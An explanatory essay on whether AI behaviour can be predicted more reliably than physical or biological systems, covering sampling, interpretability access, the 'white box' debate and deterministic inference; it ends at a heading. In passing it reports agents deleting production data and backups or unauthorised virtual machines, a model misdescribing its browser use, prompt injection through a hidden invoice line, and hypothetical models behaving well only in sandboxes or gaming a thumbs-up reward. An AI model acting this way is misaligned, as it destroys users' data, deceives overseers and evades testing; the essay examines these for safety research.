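# Could the study of AI behaviour outdo the physical sciences? Full access, exact reruns and cheap experiments

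## What would a science of AI behaviour have to predict?

Researchers who study AI behaviour try to explain and predict what AI systems do. Today they mostly study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and behind software agents that write code, send messages and manage files. They give these systems tasks and record the results, and they examine the numbers the systems use to compute. Some researchers expect this work to go unusually well because a computer program is easier to inspect and experiment on than a star or a cell. How much this helps depends on what they have to predict.

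### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a very long series of simple arithmetic operations, that takes in a text and computes what is likely to come next. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. These operations use a large set of numbers, called weights, that stay the same for every text and determine how the network turns input into output. The operations also produce many intermediate values, called activations, which change from text to text.

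One pass through the network ends in a list of probabilities, one for each token in the model's vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. Software then draws a token at random in accordance with those probabilities, a step that engineers call sampling, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred passes. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

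P(answer | input) = P(t₁ | input) × P(t₂ | input, t₁) × P(t₃ | input, t₁, t₂) × …

Here t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the tokens in order, and the vertical bar means "given". Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so an unlikely token sampled early can change the rest of the answer.

The same loop lets a model act. In an agent, the surrounding software looks for commands in the model's text, runs them on a computer and adds the results to the text before the next pass. Suppose a small company uses an agent to manage its files and has told it never to delete a user's backups. The owner writes that the disk is full. The agent lists the folders, compares their sizes and begins to write a deletion command. When it reaches the folder's name, the model might give the cache folder a probability of 0.9998 and the backup folder 0.0001. In almost every run the agent clears the cache, but in about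 one run in ten thousand it names the backup folder instead, and the software deletes the backups.

### Training and use

The weights come from training, which is a separate computation from use and normally finishes before any customer sees the model. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into it: an architecture (the layout of the network's operations), a body of data, a task and a learning rule. The task takes the form of a score, the loss, which is high when the network does badly on the data. The usual learning rule is a variant of

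θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

where θ(t) stands for all the weights at step t, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. In words: find out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, make that change, and repeat a great many times.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and some skill at reasoning. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions, a human judge or an automatic check scores them, and the learning rule adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The developer usually freezes the weights after that, but some developers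 keep updating a model after release. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that earlier test results then describe a model that is no longer running.

Humans therefore choose the learning rule and the data, and training produces the behaviour. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A programmer can write a line of code that stops an ordinary backup tool from deleting certain files, but the assistant's network has no such line. Its instruction about backups is input text, and training has made the model likely to follow such instructions.

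### From the test to the live system

Before releasing a model, developers test it in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a computer that the tester can restore if the model ruins a folder. They need to know how the model will act on a machine where nobody can undo the damage.

A case close to the backup example occurred in April 2026. According to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, a coding agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misread a routine task and deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a company whose software runs rental businesses. The outage lasted 30 hours. Part of the fault lay outside the model. In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Jer Crane of PocketOS objects that the hosting service kept the backups on the same volume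 as the live data and let a single call erase both without confirmation. A forecast of what an agent will do to backups must therefore account for the permissions and tools around the model as well as its weights.

PocketOS could rebuild some of its records by hand, and other companies could learn from its loss. Engineers have improved most technologies this way, by letting things fail and changing the next version. The method stops working once a system reaches critical capabilities, the level at which its failure could be catastrophic and impossible to correct afterwards. OpenAI's risk framework uses "Critical" more narrowly, for a threshold applied to one field at a time, such as cybersecurity. Skill in cybersecurity does indicate how damaging a failure could become. In expert-led tests at OpenAI, its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined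 them into an attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the host computer.

For such systems, developers have to predict behaviour outside the conditions they have tested. The stakes, surroundings and scale all change between the sandbox and the live machine. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a typical test set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. The model also changes, since the first system to reach critical capabilities will probably be a stronger successor to the ones now available for study.

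### Four prediction targets

"What will the assistant do?" can mean several things, and a method that answers one version of the question may be useless for another. The narrowest version is what the assistant will write next, given an exact text. A developer who holds the weights can get the probabilities by running the network, without any theory. But the developer needs the exact text, which does not exist until a user has typed the request and the computer has returned its list of folders.

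Many different outputs can also have the same effect. The assistant can destroy a backup by deleting the folder, overwriting it or reformatting the disk. Jones and colleagues define the *elicitation probability* of a query as the chance that a sampled output shows a given behaviour, whatever its wording. A single pass through the model gives the probability of one fixed output, but a behaviour can have many possible wordings, so they sampled each query 100 times or more and counted the outputs that showed it. The equivalent for the assistant would be to send the full-disk request 10,000 times in a sandbox and count the runs that end with a backup missing.

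A company with many customers will care more about how often a behaviour occurs across all user requests, such as how many of 100,000 tasks end with a lost backup. That frequency depends on both the model and its inputs. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) describes simulated office tasks with ambiguous instructions and easily confused files. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took a destructive action in 2.9% of them and Astra in 0.0%. When the testers added a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, Sol's rate also fell to 0.0%, with no change to its weights. The testers had made these tasks difficult on purpose, so the 2.9% figure is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary office work.

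OpenAI uses a different method to forecast faults in ordinary use, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's last reply, has the new model write one instead, and counts the faults. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 the method might give 15 or 6.67. That is accurate enough to be useful for planning, though individual forecasts can miss badly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full account by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports the worst miss for GPT-5.4. The model had a habit of using a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2.

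An average rate also doesn't show whether a failure has a specific trigger, which affects how a developer can fix it. One assistant might always delete backups in response to a single odd phrasing that appears in one in a million requests, while another might delete them with a probability of one in a million whatever the request. Their average rates are equal. Jones and colleagues distinguish such cases by measuring the *behavior frequency*, the share of queries whose probability of eliciting the behaviour is above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of one half, the behavior frequency is one in a million for the first assistant and zero for the second. The first assistant's developer can look for the odd phrasing and train the response to it away, but the second's has no particular phrasing to look for.

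For both assistants, small probabilities add up over many tasks. If each of *n* independent tasks has probability *p* of causing a deletion, the probability of at least one deletion is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million and there are a million tasks a day, that probability is about 63% on the first day. Jones and colleagues let the probability vary between queries and call the overall probability of at least one bad output the *aggregate risk*. In their experiments, it could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the bad output.

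The owner, however, said "never", which rules out even rare failures and so depends on the assistant's worst behaviour over all inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. An attacker can also choose inputs to cause a failure, for example by hiding a line in an invoice telling the assistant that the old backups are corrupt and should be deleted. Security researchers call this prompt injection. OpenAI tried 1,810 such attacks, covering several kinds of harm, on Astra with its safeguards switched on, and estimated that 8.5% would succeed within 15 attempts, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a search gives only a lower bound on the worst case, since a more skilful attacker may do better. Barez and colleagues state the general rule that tests of behaviour can confirm that a model has a capability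 but cannot verify that it lacks one. OpenAI gives a similar warning about the zeros in its own report.

Unless the surrounding software blocks deletions, no one can guarantee that a language model will never delete anything, because the last step of the standard network gives every token a probability above zero. The strongest possible guarantee is a bound, for example that no input raises the probability of a deletion above one in a trillion. Searching for the worst case can also mislead. Jones and colleagues observe that an automated search may find inputs too rare ever to occur in practice. A developer who works only on those may neglect a fault that real users will soon meet.

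So far we have assumed that the model already exists. Before a model is trained, there are no weights to run, and the developer has only the plan for it and the record of its predecessors. That record is uneven. OpenAI's monitoring system marks behaviour as serious if a reasonable user would not expect it and would strongly object to it, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved more often by this standard than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, although the absolute rates stayed low. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. The model could not find them, picked three others without asking, and ran the cleanup on those, possibly destroying unsaved work. The trend reversed with Astra, for which OpenAI counted 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated tasks, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

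Extrapolating from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol would have led to a forecast that Astra would cause more data loss. OpenAI got the direction right by running Astra, which it could do only after training it. Anthropic's models show some of the same unevenness. In June 2026 Anthropic rated its new model Mythos 5 as slightly worse behaved than the earlier Mythos Preview, and reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

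### Calculating beyond the tested range

Engineers in older fields also have to make promises about things nobody has tried, and they do it largely by calculation. Mission planners use the laws of motion and gravitation to calculate a probe's path to a planet no probe has visited. A structural engineer can calculate the load at which a steel beam will bend before anyone has made the beam. Physicists also know roughly where these theories stop being accurate. Newton's mechanics, for example, goes wrong at speeds near that of light, and physicists can use relativity to calculate the error.

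No comparable theory of model behaviour exists. Nobody can calculate from the assistant's weights, or from the plan for its successor, the conditions under which it will delete a backup. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of training to emerge and propose calling it learning mechanics. They describe present understanding as "primitive" and say that developers found their training methods largely by trial and error. The work they see as the start of this theory mostly concerns averages and aggregate statistics, and prioritises accurate predictions of the typical case over guarantees about the worst case.

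## Why might AI systems be easier to study than stars, cells or brains?

People who expect researchers to close this gap point out that anyone who has a neural network's weights can read every number in the network, change one and run it again. They usually compare AI research with neuroscience, because a brain also turns inputs into behaviour through a huge number of connected units, and decades of work have explained only a little of how it does so.

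### Olah's list

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared the study of artificial neural networks with the study of brains in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by finding the features and algorithms inside it. Most of his examples come from networks that recognise images. These networks consist of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The output is the neuron's activation.

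Neuroscientists can record only some of a brain's neurons, have limited control over which ones, and can show an animal relatively few pictures. Olah and his colleagues commonly record every neuron in a network for millions of pictures. The recordings contain no noise and the neurons do not fatigue. A researcher who finds a month later that a measurement is missing can still take it, because the neurons have not changed.

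Researchers also have access to an artificial network's wiring. Neuroscientists have put great effort into mapping the connectome, the graph of which neurons connect to which, but even a complete map would leave out how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. In an artificial network, those strengths are the weights, and Olah reports that a patient researcher can read algorithms directly from them.

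Image networks also have few distinct neurons. They reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, so a neuron that detects edges in one corner has copies that detect them everywhere else. Olah counts about 150 million neurons in V1, an early stage of human vision, and about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early layers of an image network called InceptionV1. A small team can study 1,000 neurons one at a time. This advantage is much weaker for language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has about 4.7 million neurons.

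Recordings show only what a neuron's activity goes along with. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs may detect a dog's head, or just an ear, or something in the background of dog photographs. To find out, researchers start from random noise and change the picture step by step so that the activation rises:

x(t+1) = x(t) + η∇a(x(t))

Here x is the picture, a(x) the neuron's activation and η the size of the step. The rule resembles the one for training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. Features appear in the final picture because they raised the activation, so if only an ear emerges, the neuron probably responds to ears. Olah cautions that researchers usually add constraints to keep the picture legible, and these also shape it. Neuroscientists have tried a similar method, training a network to imitate a biological neuron and then optimising pictures for the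 imitation. Olah doubts that this establishes causes equally well, since the picture may contain things that excite only the imitation.

Researchers can also change the network itself. Neuroscientists can use light to switch neurons on or off, a technique called optogenetics, but researchers can alter a single connection in an artificial network. In one of Olah's examples, Bau and colleagues removed trees and windows from generated images in 2018 by switching off particular neurons. In another, from 2020, Hilton and colleagues blinded a game-playing agent to one kind of enemy and left its other skills intact.

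Similar methods work on language models. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described one, activation patching, in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. A researcher asks a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, asks the same about Babe Ruth in a second run, and then copies the activations of one part of the network from the Jordan run into the Ruth run. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part carried the relevant knowledge. A researcher could do the same with two runs of the file assistant, one with the instruction about backups and one without it, to find where in the network the instruction takes effect.

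Ameisen, an Anthropic researcher, describes a related experiment in O'Reilly's *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability*. His team asked a model about Michael Jordan and about an invented person, Michael Batkin. One group of neurons promoted "I don't know" as the default answer, and another group switched that default off when the name was famous. When the team forced the "famous" neurons on for an unknown name, the model answered anyway. The researchers found the same pattern behind some of the answers the model makes up in ordinary use.

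Even a controlled experiment of this sort can mislead. Nanda describes a study that edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, which suggested that the edit had replaced a stored fact. But when researchers told a model edited this way that they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, it answered Rome. Nanda argues that the edit had overridden the old fact without removing it.

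The last advantage Olah lists is that researchers everywhere can study the same network. Every animal's brain has different neurons, and a neuroscientist who finds an interesting one soon loses it, because the probe has to come out or the animal dies. Neuron 4c:447 in the standard version of InceptionV1 detects cars, and anyone who downloads the network can check this. Researchers can share a network this way only if its developer publishes the weights. Olah is also glad not to have to weigh laboratory animals' suffering against the value of an experiment, although he thinks researchers should ask whether networks might at some point deserve moral consideration.

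Olah admits to knowing little about neuroscience, but neuroscientists describe the difference in much the same way. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026), a review of how brains combine the senses, calls network models "fully observable" and "fully malleable". Neuroscientists also test their own tools on artificial networks, where they can see everything, to find out whether the tools yield meaningful insights.

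### Restoring the subject after each experiment

People remember an experiment, and what they remember affects the next one. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, and Nora Belrose, who then led interpretability research at the non-profit group EleutherAI, argued in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* that AI researchers can avoid this by resetting an AI's "memories" each time. They say this makes experiments perfectly reproducible and prevents the AI from adapting to them (quoted in Steven Byrnes, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, 2023).

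To test whether a written policy would stop the file assistant from deleting backups, a developer can give the same model the same full disk with and without the policy. A psychologist testing office workers would need two groups, because people would remember the test if they took it twice, and would have to allow for differences between the groups. The developer still needs many runs because sampling is random, but they all come from the same subject. Pope also considered AIs cheap to study, since even the largest models of 2023 cost a fraction of what human participants do, and a method worked out on one copy applies to all the others.

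Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn in the way brains do, objects that the argument assumes a model's weights stay fixed after training, whereas a system that keeps learning changes whenever it reads something new, which puts every earlier experiment in doubt. Belrose replied in the comments under Byrnes's essay that developers can return a system to a previous state and study the learning itself by letting the system learn for a while in various environments and watching the results. These methods make it possible to experiment on such a system, but the version in use would keep learning from events that no experimenter chose. Even for a model with fixed weights, "perfectly reproducible" is too strong, because small differences in the arithmetic can make two runs diverge.

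### Complexity instead of opacity

Researchers who have the data and code can inspect training as fully as the finished model. Simon and colleagues write that nothing about the learning process is hidden. Deep learning engineers wrote the equations that govern it, whereas scientists who study other complex systems often have to infer such equations from observations. The engineers can also record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value during training.

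Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity. The effect of changing one weight depends on the other weights, and the course of training depends in subtle ways on settings such as the size of each step. Researchers can also inspect every example in a training set and still lack a simple description of the whole.

Physicists can't follow every molecule in a gas, but they found laws that relate its pressure, volume and temperature. Simon and colleagues argue that similar regularities lie beneath the complexity of deep learning. Knowing a system's equations does not guarantee a simpler way to predict its behaviour, though. Engineers have had the equations of fluid flow since the nineteenth century, but they still depend heavily on wind tunnels and large simulations to study turbulence.

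### Four kinds of researcher

*AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) describes how little of the brain neuroscientists can observe. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. Scanners outside the skull pick up only coarse electrical activity or blood flow, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the cells. The table compares neuroscientists' access with that of an astronomer, a particle physicist and an AI researcher who has a model's weights.

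| | Astronomer | Particle physicist | Neuroscientist | AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Observe** | Light and other signals that reach the solar system | Traces that collision products leave in a detector | Coarse activity, or a tiny fraction of the neurons (Belrose's account) | Every weight, and every neuron's response to any input, as Olah describes |
| **Repeat** | Can wait for a similar event but not restage one | Can stage the same kind of collision billions of times, with random outcomes | Cannot rerun a brain in exactly the same conditions, as Nanda told Wiblin | Can restore a saved model and run it again, as Pope and Belrose argue |
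| **Alter** | Nothing outside the solar system | The type and energy of the colliding particles | Some neurons, for example by optogenetics, as Olah notes | Any input, activation or weight |
| **Copy** | Cannot copy a star | Has no need to, since all protons are alike | Cannot copy a brain, and each has different neurons, as Olah notes | Can copy the file exactly |
| **Cost** | About $10 billion for the James Webb Space Telescope | Several billion dollars for the Large Hadron Collider | Laboratory work, animals and ethical review | Very little for a small recording, far more for training a frontier model |

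AI researchers have the most freedom, but not in every respect. Particle physicists also have identical specimens and can stage enormous numbers of collisions, but they cannot look inside a single collision and change one step of it.

Astronomers have the least experimental freedom of the four, but one of the best records of prediction. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. They couldn't experiment on planets or repeat an orbit, but they had Newton's theory of gravitation and a system simple enough to calculate by hand. AI researchers also need a theory, and their experimental freedom should help them find and test one.

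### The dispute over "white box"

Engineers call a system a black box if they can see only its inputs and outputs. Belrose called neural networks white boxes because developers have "full read-write access" to their internals. This started an argument in which the two sides meant different things by "white box".

Belrose thinks the access matters because it makes gradient descent, the usual learning rule, possible. A developer who tried to improve a network by trial and error would have to nudge each weight in turn and see whether the score got better, which for a billion weights means a billion runs. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing the gradient, works backwards through the network from the final score and finds the effect of all billion nudges at once, using roughly as much computation as two more runs. Nobody can do this to a brain. Parents have to rely on rewards,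 punishments and good examples, and their children often don't behave as they want. In *AI is easy to control*, Belrose and Pope used this contrast to argue that AI will be easier to control than people are, and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI, took "white box" as a claim about understanding. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), he replied that there is a huge gap between having a model's weights and knowing what happens inside it. He granted that having the weights is a reason for hope, but thought interpretability research was too slow and likely to make AI more capable before making it safe. Pope answered in the comments that Soares had completely missed the point. He wrote that optimisation with access to a system's internals controls it better than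 optimisation without, even if the person in charge "has no idea how the system functions internally", and that this argument had almost nothing to do with interpretability.

A footnote in *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* reconciles the terms "black box" and "white box" by describing models as black boxes to people but not to the training algorithm. Byrnes was tired of the argument and asked everyone to drop both terms. He proposed two statements he hoped all sides could accept. First, if a model reliably writes "apple" after a certain prompt, it might take decades to explain in a satisfying way why it did not write "banana", whereas aircraft designers could soon explain an odd tilt in thin air. Second, anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and activations and run gradient descent on it, which is impossible even with a mouse's brain. Byrnes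 thought neither fact was enough by itself to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic. Kaj Sotala, commenting on the essay, doubted the "decades" and guessed that researchers could have a fairly rigorous toolkit for such questions in under ten years if the design of language models does not change too much.

### Control and prediction

Pope and Belrose were defending control through optimisation, in which a developer chooses a score and adjusts the weights until the model does well on it. Soares was asking about understanding a model well enough to predict what it will do in conditions the developer has never scored.

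Optimisation clearly gives developers considerable control. They use it to turn a network that only continues text into a useful assistant, without knowing which weights make it helpful. But gradient descent responds only to differences in the score. Suppose two versions of the file assistant both leave the backups intact in all 10,000 sandbox tasks used for training, but one would do so anywhere and the other only when it recognises a sandbox. If their outputs on those tasks are the same, their scores are too, so training does not favour the safe version.

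Belrose answers that gradient descent strongly favours the simplest network that scores well. A secret plan would require extra machinery that doesn't improve the score, so training would tend to remove it. Mikhail Samin (2023) rejects this argument in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*. He expects that a capable enough system could score well with almost any goal, because it would understand that a high score served that goal. Training would then improve its scoring without changing its goal.

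Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, took a position between them in the comments under Byrnes's essay. He agreed that developers have white-box access to AI systems, more control over their training than anyone has over a person's upbringing, and better ways to find out which methods work. He was very optimistic about language models not much smarter than the smartest people. He worried mainly about far smarter systems that behave well in a laboratory and are then released where people cannot easily monitor them. He did not think anyone understood the preferences built into training well enough to rule out a model that hides its goals until it is released.

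Marks also worried that training could favour subtle errors, because human judges reward answers that look good to them and would miss such errors. And if a satisfied user always presses a thumbs-up button, a model could learn to pursue the button press instead of the user's satisfaction, and the two would look the same during training.

These doubts are about what a trained model will do when conditions change, and a developer can't settle them by improving the score further. The developer has to either test the model under the new conditions, which may be too dangerous, or reliably predict what it will do. So the claim to test from here on is that full access and cheap, repeatable experiments will let researchers predict how a model behaves in conditions where nobody has tried it.

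## Can a model's behaviour be rerun exactly?

Sampling is the only step at which a language model's software uses chance on purpose. Users can turn this randomness off by setting the *temperature*, which controls it, to zero. The software then always takes the most probable token, but the same request still often gets different answers because of the way computers round numbers. An exact rerun, in which every intermediate value is identical, takes deliberate engineering. It is harder for a long chain of reasoning than for a short answer, and harder still for an agent at work or a whole training run.

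### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractions in floating point, a kind of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. A computer that kept three digits would add 23.4 to 1,230, get 1,253.4 and round it to 1,250. Each addition can lose a little in this way, and the loss depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example, in which 1e20 is programmers' notation for 10²⁰:

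(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

On the first line, 0.1 is too small to change a number as large as 1e20, so it is lost before the subtraction. On the second, the large numbers cancel first and 0.1 remains. Language models are especially prone to such rounding errors because developers often run them in a format called BF16, which keeps only two to three significant digits.

Models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time. People often attribute the varying answers to parallel parts of the chip finishing in an unpredictable order and adding up their results in that order, but the lab found that this doesn't happen when a model answers a request.

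The order changes because a server processes many users' requests in batches, and the software divides the sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers on a chip with two processors. If a request arrives alone, the software splits its sum between the two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, each processor can handle whole requests, and the software computes the same sum as ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results may differ in the last digit.

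The number of other requests affects how the sum is rounded, though no other user's text enters it. A user can neither see nor control that number.

### Eighty answers to one question

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large model with published weights. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

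The researchers then switched to *batch-invariant* routines, which divide each request's sums the same way no matter how many requests the server is handling. With these routines, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Rounding changes the text only where two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Rounding would not change the file assistant's choice at the step where it gives the cache folder a probability of 0.9998, but rounding at a near-tie earlier in its reasoning could change the text that leads up to the command.

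In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured what happens after such a change. They ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again in changing batches. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they had almost nothing in common.

Random sampling makes exact reruns only slightly harder. A formula generates the "random" numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence. Developers have to make sure that each request keeps its own sequence when the other requests in its batch change. SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, does this by computing each request's random numbers from that request's seed.

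### The price of exactness

Batch-invariant routines are slower because they don't use the fastest way of dividing the work. Thinking Machines Lab timed them on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, the first exact version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34.35%.

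Other groups have since found ways to avoid some of the slowdown. Gond and colleagues let the model write at full speed, then recheck its tokens in blocks of a fixed size and go back to the last matching token if they find a difference. Only requests that need exactness go through the check. Zhao and colleagues pad each batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant, which works well on a busy server and badly on a quiet one. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps many of the fast routines and fixes only the choices that depend on the batch.

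Large models run on several GPUs at once, and changing the number of GPUs also changes the order of addition. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solve this by adding numbers in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on. This tree of additions stays the same however many GPUs are used.

| Method | What can change without changing the answer | Cost compared with standard software |
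|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | The batch | 62% more time |
| LMSYS | The batch | 34% more time on average |
| Gond and colleagues | The batch | 2% less output per second when one request in 11 needs exactness |
| Zhao and colleagues | The batch | 68% more time in one measured step |
| Zhang and colleagues | The batch and the number of GPUs | 22–63% more time |
| Xin and colleagues | The batch | 4–17% more time per token |

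These groups used different models and machines, so the table gives only a rough ranking. The older method can also be far slower than first reported. On the larger models that Xin and colleagues tested, SGLang's exact mode took up to 6.34 times as long per token as its standard mode, and the exact mode of vLLM, another popular program, took up to 10.3 times as long. Zhao and colleagues report 15–324% more output per second with their method than with batch-invariant routines.

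Some modes that developers describe as deterministic are not fully deterministic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang by changing the batch, splitting the prompt in different places and reusing stored results from earlier requests. Most configurations passed every test on one Llama model, but all four configurations failed some comparisons in every category on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model. A comparison failed if the scores used to compute the probabilities differed in at least one bit, which need not change the text. Qin and colleagues built their own system, proved that its scores depend only on the text and the fixed setup, and found no mismatch in 5,488 comparisons. The proof assumes that some components, such as the compiler, work correctly.

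### Long reasoning on different machines

Laboratories that want to repeat each other's work will often have different GPUs. Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero in 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. Accuracy varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, on the AIME mathematics competition. Its standard deviation across the 12 settings was 9.15 percentage points, or a little under three of the test's 30 problems. On a test with 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points.

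Near-ties are more likely to occur in long reasoning. On the 500-problem test, more than 90% of the model's answers diverged at some point when the settings changed. Only 2.2% did when Yuan and colleagues ran the model in FP32, a format with about seven decimal digits. Answers can still diverge in FP32 because the order of addition varies, and the format roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs.

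Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fixed the order of the arithmetic in the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's work. Their results were identical to the last bit on three generations of Nvidia GPU. They did not change other operations, such as the attention step that relates tokens to one another.

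### Agents in a changing world

Cooper and colleagues also traced one difference to the prompt rather than to arithmetic. The standard prompt format of one Llama model includes the current date, so when their tests ran past midnight, the model received slightly different text. Up to 37.6% of the prompts that should have produced matching answers no longer did. The mismatches at first looked like a hardware fault, but they stopped when the researchers kept the date constant.

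Besides the date, an agent takes in every file listing, web page and error message it encounters. If the file assistant works in a sandbox, a developer can save an image of the whole virtual computer, including its disk and clock, and restore it before each run. With an exact mode and a saved seed, the assistant will then take the same actions again.

A live website may change between runs, and a person who has already answered the agent's email will not answer it again as if for the first time. The developer can replay the run as it happened by recording what came back and feeding the recording to the agent. But if the developer changes something and the agent then sends a different email, the recording contains no reply to it. The developer has to write one or have another model play the correspondent, and the result depends partly on how realistic the reply is.

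### Repeating a training run

Training starts from random weights and shuffles the data, and the developer can control both with a seed. Calculating the gradient is harder to control. In one commonly used part of the calculation, parallel processors add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish, which can vary between runs. The common explanation for differing results, which is wrong for a model in use, is therefore correct here. According to Thinking Machines Lab, one widely used alternative avoids the problem but needs 40% more arithmetic for that operation.

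*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what must match for someone to rebuild a model exactly: the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers actually drawn, the software versions and the hardware. Even if a developer publishes all of this information, others may still be unable to reproduce the weights bit for bit.

Exact reruns are possible under controlled conditions, though. LMSYS and its partners ran the same reinforcement learning twice on Qwen3-8B and got identical training curves. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a much larger Chinese model, describes deterministic routines for pretraining, later training and use. The developers built these routines partly to make training reproducible and faults easier to find.

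Developers also have a commercial reason to want exactness. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the model's answers and another recalculates their probabilities to update the weights. Xin and colleagues found that with standard software, the two programs' probabilities matched exactly on only 1.0–47.7% of tokens. In one of their experiments, training collapsed with the standard software and stayed stable with the exact version. Thinking Machines Lab prevented a similar collapse with a statistical correction, so exactness isn't the only remedy. But if exact arithmetic makes training more reliable, developers will probably pay for it whether or not safety researchers ask them to.

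An exact repeat of training produces the same model, so it cannot show whether a behaviour follows from the training method or from luck, such as the order in which the data arrived. To find out, researchers change only the random seed and compare the resulting models. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to an existing family of small language models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. The researchers compared the models' scores on standard tasks, their internal representations and the course of their training. Most runs developed in much the same way, with a few outliers.

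Larger differences can appear on inputs unlike the training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only the seed. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

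BERT is small and old, and a modern model would do this task easily. But the result is a reason for caution when predicting behaviour in untested conditions from behaviour in tested ones. A developer could look for such differences by training many versions from different seeds, which is affordable for small models but rarely for frontier models.

### Changing one step of a run

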